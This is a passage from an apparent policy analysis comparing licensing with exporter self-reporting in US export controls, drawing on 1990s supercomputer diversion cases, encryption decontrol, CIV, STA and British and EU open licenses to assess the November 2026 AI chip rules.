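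The lower the chance of detection, the larger the discount for self-reporting has to be. If BIS halves the $20 million fine, a company that reports itself pays $10 million, so reporting makes financial sense only if the chance of detection is at least 50%. BIS can also widen the gap between the two fines by punishing companies for not disclosing, as it has done since 2023, but only up to the legal maximum.

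A low chance of detection creates a worse problem, because the illegal sale is profitable whether or not the seller confesses. If the chance is 5%, the seller's expected penalty is $1 million, so it will confess only if BIS asks for $1 million or less, and the sale earned $5 million. Leniency makes enforcement cheaper, but it cannot make up for weak detection unless BIS spends the savings on catching more of the violators who don't confess.

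In Kaplow and Shavell's model, "self-reporting" means confessing to a violation. A dishonest seller can file BIS's monthly reports without confessing anything, so the model supports treating disclosures leniently but not replacing licenses with reports.

The model also helps explain who will follow BIS's November advice to disclose past sales "for" Chinese companies that rented most of a data center. A seller that thinks a court would reject BIS's reading has a low expected penalty and little reason to disclose them.

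### Prior control or later punishment

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell asked when society should control a risky activity in advance and when it should make people pay for harm afterwards. He compared safety regulation with lawsuits for damages, not licenses with fines, but his four considerations fit export controls fairly well.

- **Knowledge.** Later liability works better when private parties understand the risks better than the government does. Exporters know more about their products and orders, while the government may know more about a buyer's military ties.
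- **Ability to pay.** Prior regulation works better when the harm could exceed what the offender owns, because nobody fears losing money they don't have.
- **Escape.** Prior regulation also works better when offenders are likely to avoid paying for the harm.
- **Administrative cost.** Later liability is usually cheaper, because the government acts only when something goes wrong. BIS handles tens of thousands of license applications a year, compared with its 53 administrative cases in fiscal 2025.

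For ordinary goods sold to established companies, the cost of reviewing every sale is a strong argument for punishing violations afterward instead. Advanced AI chips raise three difficulties that favor reviewing sales beforehand.

Fines cannot undo some harms, such as a Chinese military laboratory using smuggled chips to train a model. Fines depend on the value of the goods, and 1,000 H100s could do damage to American security worth far more than twice their price. Prompt disclosure could reduce the harm by letting officials alert customs or a host government before the chips move again. Robert Innes made this point about pollution in *Remediation and Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement* (1999), arguing that early self-reporting allows earlier cleanup. Chips stay useful for several years, so even a late recovery has some value, but a seller that discloses after five years of sales has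 probably left little to recover.

Other offenders are beyond American reach. BIS can blacklist a trader in Shenzhen, but it usually cannot collect a fine from him or arrest him. Denial orders can also achieve little against such targets, as the Russian airlines show. The Bureau's case list for fiscal 2025 includes renewed temporary orders against Aeroflot and several others over flights into Russia. These orders can deter people from servicing the planes, but they did not resolve the violations. A license requirement at least gives officials a chance to stop the American supplier's sale.

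A seller deceived by a buyer's false ownership papers does not know it has a violation to disclose. Penalties can still make sellers check more carefully, and BIS does punish careless mistakes, as it did with GlobalFoundries. But Jennifer Arlen argued in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994) that a firm may monitor its employees less if what it finds increases its own liability. BIS tries to counter this by giving credit for effective compliance programs and refusing to excuse deliberate ignorance. Neither policy gives an honest exporter the intelligence that a licensing official might have.

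### Evidence from polluters and cartels

The best evidence on self-policing comes from American environmental law. Since 1995, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has waived or reduced punitive fines for companies that find, promptly disclose and correct their own violations.

In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Michael Toffel and Jodi Short compared facilities that disclosed violations with similar ones that did not, before and after the disclosures. Regulators later inspected the disclosing facilities less often, yet those facilities improved their compliance and environmental performance. This is encouraging for BIS because it suggests that an agency can safely move some attention away from companies that confess. But the companies chose to disclose, and even careful matching cannot rule out that they had already decided to improve.

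*Coerced Confessions* (2008), an earlier study by the same researchers, found that facilities were more likely to disclose if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them. Sarah Stafford's *Should You Turn Yourself In?* (2007) found a similar result for hazardous waste, where facilities that inspectors visited often were more likely to disclose. It also found that disclosure reduced the chance of a future inspection, which gives a company a reason to disclose a minor violation to avoid scrutiny of a larger one.

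Some evidence suggests that companies mainly disclose minor violations. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico compared violations that companies disclosed to the EPA with those the agency found itself. The disclosed violations were typically minor and more likely to involve paperwork than emissions. BIS's many warning letters fit the same pattern, so the number of disclosures is a poor measure of how much serious diversion the policy uncovers.

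Price-fixing offers a more hopeful comparison because, like smuggling, it is secret and involves several parties. In *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009), Nathan Miller analyzed 20 years of American cartel cases and estimated that leniency for early confessors reduced cartel formation by 59% and raised the detection rate by 62%. These estimates depend on a model because nobody can observe undetected cartels. Leniency works partly because each member fears that another will confess first. Members of a smuggling ring may share that fear, but an exporter they have fooled knows too little to confess.

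The environmental findings apply better to large American chip sellers, which have compliance departments and expect to deal with BIS for years, than to resellers and foreign data centers. Inspectors can return to a factory to measure its emissions, but a seller's chips may be in another country under someone else's control.

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Short and Toffel used data on American industrial facilities from 1993 to 2003 and found that companies were more likely to keep their promises to police themselves when regulators watched them closely, and less likely when they had poor compliance records. This is a reason to let only exporters with good records report instead of applying for a license, and to inspect them regularly. The November 2026 rule instead makes monthly reporting depend on where the buyer has its headquarters, regardless of the seller's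 record.

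## Supercomputer exports in the 1990s

In January 1996 the United States began letting companies ship powerful computers to civilian buyers in China, Russia and India without a license, leaving the exporter to decide whether a buyer was civilian. Within 14 months, American machines had reached two Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a Chinese military institute. Congress then required exporters to notify the government before each sale, and officials objected to about one in nine of the sales that exporters had judged acceptable.

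### The 1996 rule

The Bureau of Export Administration, renamed BIS in 2002, rated computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Like TPP, MTOPS measures theoretical speed rather than performance on a particular task. A desktop computer with a 350-megahertz Pentium II rated about 408 MTOPS, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (1998). The bureau sorted countries into four tiers.

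| Tier | Examples | When an exporter needed a license |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan, Canada | Never |
| 2 | South Korea, Singapore, Hong Kong, Poland | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | China, Russia, India, Israel | Above 2,000 MTOPS for military or weapons-related users; above 7,000 for everyone else |
| 4 | Iran, Iraq, North Korea | Nearly always, and officials usually refused |

A new license exception covered machines between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers in Tier 3. To use it, an exporter had to work out the computer's rating, identify the user and the purpose, and make sure neither was connected to the military or to nuclear, chemical, biological or missile programs. The exporter also had to record the buyer, any middlemen, the end use and the value of the sale. If it had doubts about a buyer, it could ask the Commerce Department to investigate.

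The government also gave up the power to set conditions on these sales. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) lists 36 safeguards that officials could attach to a license, including daily inspection of usage logs, limits on remote terminals, and quarterly audits by an independent consultant at the buyer's expense. The loss was smaller in practice, because Commerce was no longer reviewing usage logs and had made no short-notice visits, according to what its officials told GAO.

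### Why the government relaxed its controls

The official reason was that commercial computers were improving so fast that machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS would be widely available within two years. This forecast came largely from a 1995 Stanford University study, which drew on information from computer companies. The study argued that controls below that level would stop working, damage the credibility of export controls and burden a vital industry. Commerce later called the old policy "a relic of the Cold War" and said that many military tasks could run on computers too ordinary to control.

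GAO found little evidence behind the decision. The Stanford study offered no data showing that the machines were uncontrollable. It also did not assess what countries such as China could do with them, although that was part of its assignment. Foreign competition was weak too, and American manufacturers reported losing no sales in Tier 3 countries to foreign suppliers. A GAO official told the Senate that the government had relaxed controls based on which processors manufacturers said they would mass-produce next, not on actual sales (Johnson, 2000).

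The industry had a good argument about delay, because most license reviews ended in approval. In fiscal 1995, officials approved 395 applications for these computers and denied one. Exporters withdrew the other 63, perhaps in some cases because they expected a refusal.

By fiscal 1997, approved licenses had fallen to 42, while exports had risen from about 300 machines to 3,330. GAO cautioned that the rule might not explain the whole change. Between January 1996 and September 1997, 77 machines went to China and 19 to India without individual licenses.

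Exporters' records of these sales were often poor. One company gave "resale" as the end use of several computers. Another reported a single middleman though it used several, and its officials said its foreign customers resold the computers to users the company could not identify.

### Three illegal sales

| Seller | Buyer | Computers | Shipped | Fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Graphics | Chelyabinsk-70, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory | 4 | 1996 | $1.2 million in 2003 |
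| IBM's Russian subsidiary | Arzamas-16, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory | 17 | October 1996 and February 1997 | $8.7 million in 1998 |
| Sun Microsystems | Changsha Institute of Science and Technology, a Chinese military institute | 1 | February 1997 | $291,000 in 2003 |

The fines for Silicon Graphics and Sun also covered other violations.

In January 1997, Silicon Graphics told the Commerce Department that it had sold the computers to the All-Russian Scientific Research Institute for Technical Physics, the official name of Chelyabinsk-70. *Selling US Supercomputers*, testimony from the Wisconsin Project, a group that opposes the spread of nuclear weapons, argues that the company's Russian sales staff must have known what the institute did. The company later pleaded guilty to two felonies, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security.

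Wisconsin Project's *Russia's Nuclear Labs Get U.S. Supercomputers* reports that, at almost the same time as the sale, the White House refused licenses to Hewlett-Packard and IBM for similar computers ordered by the same laboratory. The company that made the sale had decided for itself instead of asking permission.

IBM's subsidiary knew from at least early 1995 that Arzamas-16 did research on nuclear explosives. USIS Washington File's *IBM Unit Fined $8.5 Million for Computer Exports to Russia* (1998) reproduces the Justice Department's account. IBM applied in February 1996 for a license to sell the laboratory one computer. In May the German government, whose permission IBM also needed, refused. That month, the subsidiary opened separate talks with Ofort, an affiliate of the laboratory's agent.

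In September the subsidiary sold 16 computers and networking equipment to Ofort for about $1.5 million, knowing they were going to the laboratory. The shipment left the Netherlands by truck in early October. Later that month, Commerce told IBM it would not grant the original license for the time being. The subsidiary then sold Ofort a more powerful computer for about $600,000.

The subsidiary had given IBM's headquarters a different account, saying the machines were for oil field research (Miller, 1998, *IBM Unit Admits It Made Illegal Sales*). A local sales office that lies can mislead a compliance department in New York as well as a licensing officer in Washington.

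The subsidiary paid the maximum criminal and civil fines, about four times its revenue from the sales. It also lost the use of the license exception for two years, although it could still apply for licenses. But Russia refused to return the computers. Arms Control Today's *U.S. HPCs to Be Moved to Russian Civilian Center* reported that they went to a civilian computing center under a 1999 agreement.

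The Bureau of Industry and Security charged that Sun shipped a server rated at about 2,700 MTOPS and falsely declared a Hong Kong warehouse as the final recipient. A machine of that power could go to Hong Kong without a license. The following month, a reseller there forwarded the server to the Changsha institute, also known as the National University of Defense Technology.

Officials also alleged that Sun's Hong Kong unit had caused someone to tell them the server was for "city electricity". After officials demanded Sun's records, an employee allegedly changed the stated use on a compliance letter from "Education Only" to "Electricity City". Sun settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sun Microsystems Fined $291,000 in Crackdown*.

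Sun's settlement came nearly seven years after the export and resolved 24 charges, including one over a sale to the Egyptian army. At the time, the law capped civil fines at $11,000 per violation, so BIS could not have fined Sun much more. In 2025, BIS imposed a much larger penalty on Cadence in a case involving what appears to be the same university.

All three sales broke the 1996 rule, but a license requirement might not have prevented all of them, because IBM's subsidiary had already bypassed one refusal. The Silicon Graphics sale is the strongest evidence against letting exporters decide, because officials turned down similar orders from the same laboratory.

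The sales to Russia became public in January 1997, when Russia's atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, revealed that his agency had bought two American supercomputers, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Expose About Russian Purchase of Advanced U.S. Computers*.

### Ten days to object

Congress reversed part of the policy in the defense authorization act for fiscal 1998, which became law in November 1997. Starting in February 1998, exporters had to notify the Bureau of Export Administration before using the exception for Tier 3. Five agencies then had ten days to object, compared with 25 days under today's notice for lower-tier AI chips. If any agency objected, the notice became a license application.

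Officials could not pause the ten-day period to investigate a buyer or ask for more information, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Exports of High Performance Computers Under License Exception CTP* (1998). If nobody objected, the exporter could ship on the eleventh day, but it remained liable if it knew of a forbidden use. It also had to report the shipment within 30 days and identify the machines by model or serial number.

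The Clinton administration had opposed the requirement. Its national security adviser, Sandy Berger, warned of a "bureaucratic logjam", according to the Wisconsin Project's *New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers*. Yet the head of the bureau had testified that the requirement would affect only about two computers a week. There were in fact about 16 notices a week, and agencies still cleared most of them without requiring a license.

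GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) counted the results from February 3, 1998 to March 19, 1999:

| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Notices | 938 |
| Allowed without a license | 828 |
| Objections, requiring a license application | 101 |
| Returned as incomplete | 9 |

Exporters could not use a notice for a buyer they knew to be military, so they believed all these sales were civilian. Officials objected to 11% of them, mostly over possible military or weapons-related use. For example, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency objected to 29 sales to Chinese telecommunications buyers, which its officials said had close ties to the military. An exporter could easily have mistaken such a buyer for an ordinary phone company.

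An objection did not prove the exporter was wrong. Twenty-one of the objections concerned India, mainly because the United States had imposed sanctions after India's nuclear tests in May 1998. Excluding India, the objection rate was about 9%. Officials later approved 16 of the 101 applications with conditions and denied six. They returned the other 79 without a decision, often because the exporter had not supplied enough information or the buyer had canceled. GAO counted those as blocked sales, but some exporters substituted a computer below 2,000 MTOPS.

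The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency raised 59 objections and the Defense Department 55, while Commerce raised three. Agencies often stayed silent once another had objected, so these totals exaggerate the difference. They still suggest that Commerce would have missed some doubtful buyers if it had been the only agency reviewing the notices.

Nine objections were to buyers that had received similar computers without a license before the notice requirement began. GAO took this as evidence that notices worked, while Commerce replied that the nine represented only 2.61% of the earlier unlicensed exports. Four of the nine objections were to Indian buyers and were based on the sanctions, which exporters could not have foreseen. The other five, four to buyers in China and one to a buyer in Israel, are better evidence of what exporters had missed.

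### Visits to every machine

The act also required Commerce to visit every computer above 2,000 MTOPS exported to Tier 3 countries. In the first year, companies exported 390, and Commerce visited 104 of them. It visited about half of those outside China but only one of the 191 in China.

The US government had promised to inspect these computers before it had secured a way to do so. China allowed no visits before June 1998, which ruled out inspecting 105 machines. It then agreed to visits under certain conditions, including a certificate from the Chinese government. Another 82 machines could not be inspected because their exporters had not obtained certificates, which American rules did not require until 1999.

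All 104 completed visits were favorable. Another, unfinished visit found that a distributor might have sold two computers to a military user. This may be the Egyptian sale in the Sun case, which also involved two computers and a local distributor. If so, the visit uncovered a real violation, but only after the army had the computers.

GAO considered visits useful for finding and deterring physical diversion but poor at showing how a buyer used a computer. The officials who made the visits had no computer-specific training, and experts at the national laboratories said a computer's real use was easy to conceal. A proper check would have required examining the computer's data, which GAO called costly and intrusive.

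Commerce complained that the visits took staff away from investigations and would become impossible as powerful computers grew cheaper. It could not give GAO an example of another check it had missed because of them, or say when they would become impossible. But its general point was sound, because officials who had to visit every machine could not concentrate on the suspicious ones.

### The thresholds rise

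In July 1999 President Clinton raised the Tier 3 limit for civilian buyers to 12,300 MTOPS. After a congressional review period, the limit for military buyers and the threshold for notices both rose to 6,500. Sun's 2,700-MTOPS server would then have been well below the limit for a military buyer, though a known link to weapons of mass destruction or missiles could still have required a license.

The government dropped the notices altogether on March 20, 2001, just over three years after they began, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Policy and Processing Guidance for High Performance Computer Licenses*. By then the president had announced a sixth revision of the controls, and another followed in January 2002.

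GAO did not accept the government's explanation for these changes. It testified in February 2000 that it could not assess the 1999 limits because neither law nor regulation defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable". But GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) also called the existing system for controlling these exports ineffective.

The harm was arguably small. The 77 machines that went to China by September 1997 had a combined rating of about 239,000 MTOPS, the same as about 585 Pentium II desktops. Linking that many desktops would have taken skill and wasted some of their speed, but it would not have required a restricted supercomputer. John Pike, a defense analyst, told Miller that the IBM machines were nowhere near the best supercomputers of the time.

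But an Energy Department study in June 1998 concluded that such computers could help China's nuclear program more than any other, especially if a treaty banned nuclear tests. Russia had less to gain because it already had extensive test data. The government had relaxed its controls two and a half years earlier, before it knew how much they mattered.

### How AI chips differ

The 1990s exporters had the same incentive to sell as today's chipmakers and similarly little intelligence about buyers. The closest modern parallel is the report for Chinese recommender systems, because it also depends on what the buyer does with the computers. The monthly reports on American recipients are a weaker parallel, because they depend mainly on where the buyer is headquartered.

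Chip exports are far larger than supercomputer exports were in the 1990s. A single license for China can cover 75,000 chips, almost 200 times the number of computers that American companies reported sending to all of Tier 3 in a year. Inspecting every chip is therefore unrealistic, but reviewing notices would not necessarily be harder, since officials judge buyers and one buyer may order thousands of chips.

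Buyers could link computers in the 1990s, and Arzamas-16 bought its 16 machines with equipment to connect them. Arms Control Today rated the IBM computers at about 10,000 MTOPS. If that was their combined rating, together they exceeded the 7,000 MTOPS limit for civilian buyers. The aggregate TPP limit in the November 2026 rule deals better with linked computers, but only for remote access.

Remote use was a smaller concern, but the 1996 exception still barred people from Iran, North Korea and five other countries from using the exported computers in person or over a network. Inspectors also had instructions to ask who had remote access and why. These precedents give BIS some support for limiting remote use, at least for new shipments.

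The availability of foreign alternatives is a stronger argument against export licensing for chipmakers today than it was for computer makers in the 1990s. In 1998 GAO found only three Japanese companies competing with American ones worldwide, and Japan had similar export controls. A Russian laboratory that was denied an American computer in 1996 could have few good alternatives, but a Chinese buyer denied American chips today can turn to Huawei.

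## Encryption, open licenses and other shifts to self-reporting

In January 2000, while it was still reviewing notices for supercomputers, the Bureau of Export Administration stopped requiring licenses for most encryption exports. That change has lasted, and later rules extended it. Other attempts to replace case-by-case approval were less successful. Success depended largely on what the exporter had to judge and where the buyer was.

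### Encryption

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. In December 1996 the government moved commercial encryption from its list of munitions to the Commerce Control List, and sellers needed a license for every destination except Canada. By the end of 1998, license exceptions covered weaker products worldwide and strong ones sold to banks and certain other buyers in 46 countries.

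Licensing officials rarely denied the rest. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000) counts 1,749 applications in fiscal 1999. Officials approved 1,517 of them, worth about $3.7 billion, returned 212 without a decision and denied 20.

The government then removed the requirements in stages.

| Year | What exporters no longer needed | What took its place |
|---|---|---|
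| 2000 | A license for most sales to non-government buyers | A technical review of the product, and reports after export for some products |
| 2010 | The review, for less sensitive products | A company registration and an annual list of products |
| 2016 | The registration | Extra questions in the annual list |
| 2021 | The annual list, for most mass-market products | Nothing |

Under the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), a company submitted a product for review once. It could usually start selling the product 30 days later to any non-government buyer outside seven countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism. Officials examined the product but not the customer, and the rule says the review was "not to delay or deny a proposed transaction". Sales to governments still needed a license, except for retail products.

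The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption Export Controls* (2010) let companies classify less sensitive products themselves. A company registered online, received a number and could export at once. By February 1 of the following year, it had to send a spreadsheet listing each product's name, model number, manufacturer, classification, authorization and type. Companies did not have to report in the spreadsheet who had bought the product or how many copies they had sold, so the government learned far less from it than it does from the new monthly reports on AI chips.

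The list goes to BIS and to a coordinator at Fort Meade, Maryland, where the National Security Agency has its headquarters. BIS can ask for technical details of any product on it. Under current BIS guidance, a company has to list each product only once, in the year it classifies the product.

The 2010 rule kept the 30-day review for encryption components, unpublished or nonstandard methods, and some tools for investigating computer networks. It also tightened one control by requiring a license for tools that could attack networks when the buyer was a government outside a list of close allies. In 2016 BIS made it easier to sell network equipment to less sensitive government agencies but moved some other products to a stricter category.

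The published figures mostly concern paperwork. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expected the 2010 rule to cut sales reports from 400 a year to fewer than 100. BIS's *Export Administration Regulations* (2021) predicts a 60% fall in self-classification reports, because three-quarters of them covered only mass-market products and about 80% of those products used standard encryption (0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6). It also predicts an 80% fall in notices about publicly available encryption code. Neither rule estimates how much encryption had reached people the controls were meant to keep it from.

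### Why the encryption change lasted

Foreign buyers could get encryption products from many suppliers outside the United States. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) surveyed these products for George Washington University in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*. *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) reports that they collected information on 805 products from 35 countries. The government announced its new policy three months after the 1999 survey came out. The university says the survey "arguably" helped bring about the change. That caution is warranted, because American companies had been complaining about lost market share for years.

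President Clinton's 1996 order said that exporting encryption could harm national security even where comparable foreign products existed. The bureau's 2000 report says that only a few countries could make highly sophisticated encryption, and that they generally shared American concerns. That is hard to reconcile with products from 35 countries, although the number of products is little indication of their quality.

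The government had also changed its view of the risk. In the 1990s it wanted companies to sell products with "key recovery", a way to retrieve a lost or withheld key. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* explains that officials used export controls to influence what Americans could buy at home, because most companies did not want to make two versions of a product. By 2000 the bureau listed privacy and electronic commerce among the interests its policy served. Strong encryption abroad protects criminals, but it also protects American companies and their customers. An exporter would struggle to make the same argument for selling AI chips to a Chinese military laboratory.

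The U.S. government kept loosening the rules in response to competition. Companies worried that the European Union would let its exporters ship encryption freely among member states and other specified countries. In the January 2000 rule, the government promised to respond. Later that year it dropped the 30-day wait for sales to the EU and eight other countries, along with the stricter treatment of their government agencies.

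The change would also have been hard to undo. Software is easy to copy, and a new license requirement would not remove programs that people had already downloaded. The encryption rules may therefore have lasted partly because the government had little left to control. AI chips are physical goods from a few manufacturers, so a government that regrets a lenient rule can still block future shipments.

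### A violation the annual reports would not have shown

In October 2014 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a $750,000 penalty against Wind River Systems, a software company owned by Intel. BIS said that Wind River had made 55 unlicensed exports of encryption software, worth $2.9 million, between 2008 and 2011. The buyers included foreign governments and organizations on the Entity List, in places such as China, Russia and Israel.

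Wind River disclosed the exports itself. An annual list of products would not have exposed them, because the problem was who bought the products. In *Software Companies Now on Notice That Encryption Exports May Be Treated More* (2014), the law firm Goodwin said it believed this was the first such penalty that did not involve a country under comprehensive sanctions. The near absence of earlier penalties could mean that companies had followed the rules for 14 years or that BIS had seldom looked for violations of this kind.

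### Two precedents for the chip rule

Encryption rules have long favored American parent companies. Since the end of 1998, an American company has been able to send strong encryption to its foreign subsidiaries without a license, and since 2000 it has not needed a technical review either. This preference is an older version of the headquarters test in the November 2026 chip rule.

But the subsidiaries received the encryption mainly to protect company information and develop products. Any new product they wanted to sell outside the company could need its own review. An American cloud company in Malaysia, by contrast, buys chips to rent to outsiders. The encryption precedent is therefore a stronger argument for trusting American owners with their own equipment than for trusting their customers.

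The 2000 rule also contains an early control on services. Internet and telephone companies abroad could use any American encryption product to serve the public without a license, but they needed a license to provide a service specifically for a government, such as running a private network for an agency. BIS's limit on data centers that serve Chinese companies works similarly, so the 2000 rule is another precedent for it, at least for new shipments.

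### Bulk licenses in the 1980s

During the Cold War, the Commerce Department let established exporters replace many individual licenses with a distribution license. One license covered repeated shipments to approved foreign distributors and users in non-communist countries for a limited period. It resembled today's validated end user program because the government still approved the customers, which it does not do under encryption self-classification.

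The weak point was resale, because a distributor in Western Europe could receive an American computer legally and then pass it to a buyer in the Soviet bloc without Commerce reviewing either sale individually. After diversion cases in the early 1980s, Congress and the department tightened the system in 1985. Exporters had to run internal control programs, which included screening customers, keeping records and auditing their own compliance. The government could also audit exporters and their foreign distributors.

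These were sensible changes, because the exporter that gained from faster shipping also had to pay for more checking. Nobody outside the government could tell how well they worked. Commerce published almost nothing about distribution licenses, its most widely used bulk license, and its statistics on individual licenses left out actual shipments. Morehead, a law professor, argued that the 1985 amendments had not adequately addressed the problems of export control and wanted one independent agency to take over the system.

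In 1996 the department replaced the distribution license with a "special comprehensive license", which also required an internal control program. BIS later abolished that license as well. By 1996 the Cold War had ended and much of the trade that bulk licenses once covered no longer needed permission, so the end of the distribution license is weak evidence that it had failed.

Agencies do not always enforce reporting requirements, as a related system for weapons shows. In 1994 GAO found that the State Department did not routinely collect or review the annual sales reports required under agreements to make or distribute American arms abroad. The department blamed staff shortages, and its files on the agreements were disorganized. It also approved some licenses even though the applicants had not supplied required certifications. BIS has similar staffing problems now. An exporter that learns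 nobody reads its reports has less reason to make them accurate.

### Sales to allies

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Export Control Reform Initiative* (2011) created the Strategic Trade Authorization (STA) exception for sales to places where BIS considers misuse unlikely. It covers many goods that would otherwise need a license, including some military parts. BIS expected it to eliminate up to 3,000 licenses, according to Perkins Coie's *New Export License Exception STA Now Available*. In its broadest form, STA applies to Country Group A:5, which had 36 members in 2016.

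The seller must tell the buyer how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) classifies the goods, and the buyer must sign a statement before the first shipment. In BIS's model wording, the buyer confirms that it knows the goods are being shipped under STA and accepts that it may not use a certain other exception to reexport them. If the buyer passes the goods on under STA, it must get a similar statement from the next recipient.

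This creates a paper trail that follows the goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization (STA)* (2014) says BIS routinely checks goods shipped under the exception and asks foreign companies to produce the statements. A company that resold the goods under STA without a statement has committed a violation, even if the new owner was harmless. An inspector can prove this violation much more easily than a diversion.

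A determined smuggler could sign the statement and ignore it. Still, signing makes it harder for an honest but careless distributor to claim that it didn't know the rules. BIS could add a similar requirement to its monthly chip reports by having the American recipient sign a statement that it will not move the chips or serve prohibited customers without permission.

STA has been in force for 15 years, but BIS can remove places from it. Hong Kong was in a smaller group of places eligible for some goods until June 2020, when BIS suspended the exceptions that treated it better than mainland China. The written statements had not changed, but the US government no longer regarded Hong Kong as sufficiently separate from Beijing.

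### Civilian buyers in China

The Civil End Users exception (CIV) required exporters to make a much harder judgment. They could send certain sensitive goods to Country Group D:1, which includes China and Russia, without a license or prior review by BIS if the buyer and the use were both civilian. The 1996 computer rule had relied on the same distinction for more powerful machines.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Elimination of License Exception Civil End Users (CIV)* (2020) ended the exception on June 29 of that year. BIS argued that exporters were finding it harder to tell which buyers were military because some D:1 countries, most prominently China, were deliberately combining civilian and military technology development. It also cited enforcement cases in which supposedly civilian buyers had diverted American goods to military users, but did not say in the rule how many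 cases there were.

That makes CIV unusual, because BIS gave actual diversion as a reason for restoring licenses. But there is too little evidence to show how common diversion was. Exporters did not have to file anything for technology they sent electronically, for reexports, or for transfers within a country, so BIS said it had no readily available data to estimate how many more license applications these transactions would now generate. This suggests that BIS also did not know how often exporters misused CIV for these transactions.

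BIS had relaxed the same exception four years earlier. Since 2004, companies had needed to go through a lighter review before sharing some technology with foreign nationals under CIV or a similar exception for computers. Bureau of Industry and Security (2016) reported that officials received about 410 requests, approved 230, returned 180 and denied none. BIS concluded that the review caused unnecessary delay and dropped it.

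The lack of denials was a fair reason to move staff elsewhere, but it did not show that buyers under the wider exception were safe. Officials had reviewed only a few hundred requests about individual people, and exporters judged the other CIV transactions themselves. The 2016 decision looks worse after 2020, though by then BIS was also reacting to a Chinese policy that had become more ambitious.

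BIS continued to rely on companies' own judgment after CIV ended. When it introduced the first AI chip controls in October 2022, it let American companies share the related technology, without a license, with Chinese nationals working in the United States. The agencies reasoned that licensing could hurt innovation and that companies already had an incentive to protect their technology, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China, Report Says*. The Commerce Department's inspector general checked 76 of 17,801 approved licenses for China and found none that broke the regulations. That finding provides no evidence about releases that didn't require a license.

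### British and European open licenses

The United Kingdom routinely grants standing permissions through open general export licenses, each of which lists the goods, destinations and conditions it covers. An exporter that thinks its sale fits the terms registers online and can then ship without a government ruling on the transaction. If the goods or destination fall outside the terms, the exporter has to apply for another license.

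After exports begin, compliance officers visit registered exporters or review their records remotely, comparing a sample of shipments with the license terms. They can require improvements and check again, and the government can withdraw a company's right to use the license. An open license therefore has some of the force of a pre-approved status, even though the company did not need individual approval to begin.

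The British government also publishes how many of the companies or sites it checked were compliant. BIS would do well to publish a similar rate for its AI chip reports, though outsiders would need to read it carefully. An exporter can fail because it left a license reference off an invoice, which may do no harm, or pass because its papers are in order even though the buyer later diverted the goods. Visits to registered companies also miss exporters that never registered, and the rate depends on how much officials focus on companies they suspect.

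The European Union has general authorizations that apply in every member state and are enforced by national authorities. The broadest, EU001, covers most controlled dual-use goods sent to nine partners, including the United States, Japan and the United Kingdom. Another, EU008, covers certain encryption products sent to a much wider set of destinations. Like the United States, the EU has easier rules for exports to close partners and for widely traded encryption.

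The EU's 2021 regulation added EU007, which covers software and technology that a company shares with its own subsidiaries or sister companies in certain countries. The group's controlling company must be based in the EU or one of the nine partners. The exporter must also have an internal compliance program, so officials can ask, before any sale has gone wrong, how the exporter prevents misuse. The American chip rule has the ownership test but does not require a compliance program.

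### Which arrangements lasted

| Arrangement | What the exporter has to judge | Destination | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption self-classification | What the product does | Most countries | Wider since 2010 |
| Distribution license | Whether a sale fits the approved terms | Non-communist countries | Tightened in 1985, replaced in 1996 |
| Strategic Trade Authorization | Product, destination and paperwork | Allies and a few others | In force; Hong Kong excluded |
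| Civil End Users | Whether the buyer and use are civilian | China, Russia and others | Abolished in 2020 |
| 1996 computer rule | Whether the buyer and use are civilian | China, Russia and others | Advance notices added in 1998 |
| British open general licenses | Whether a sale fits the published terms | Varies by license | In force |

Self-reporting lasted best when someone else could check the exporter's answer. BIS can test an encryption product, but it can't test a buyer's intentions. Even a Chinese buyer may not know in January that it will take military work in June.

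Friendly destinations also helped, because an allied government can search a warehouse, share its customs records or prosecute a distributor, which makes an American exporter's mistake more likely to be noticed. By contrast, CIV and the computer rule gave exporters the most responsibility in countries whose governments offered the least help with enforcement.

The pattern suggests that these conditions caused the outcomes, but there are too few cases to prove it. Governments tend to relax controls first on goods they consider safe, so self-reporting starts with easier cases than licensing does. Survival is also a crude measure of success. CIV had existed for at least 16 years when BIS abolished it, and encryption self-classification has now existed for 16, so CIV could have seemed just as durable in 2019.

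A lack of scandal also does not show that exporters complied. Suppose exporters make 1,000 shipments under an exception, buyers divert 20 of them, and inspectors check each shipment with a probability of 1%. Even if every check of a diverted shipment exposes the diversion, inspectors have about an 82% chance (0.99^20) of finding none of the 20, so the exception would probably look clean.

A better test would be to inspect a random sample of shipments some months after delivery and publish how many had moved. None of the American encryption, STA or CIV rules provides such a figure, and British compliance rates measure something different. A random sample of AI chip shipments could give a useful estimate of physical diversion, but not of remote use.
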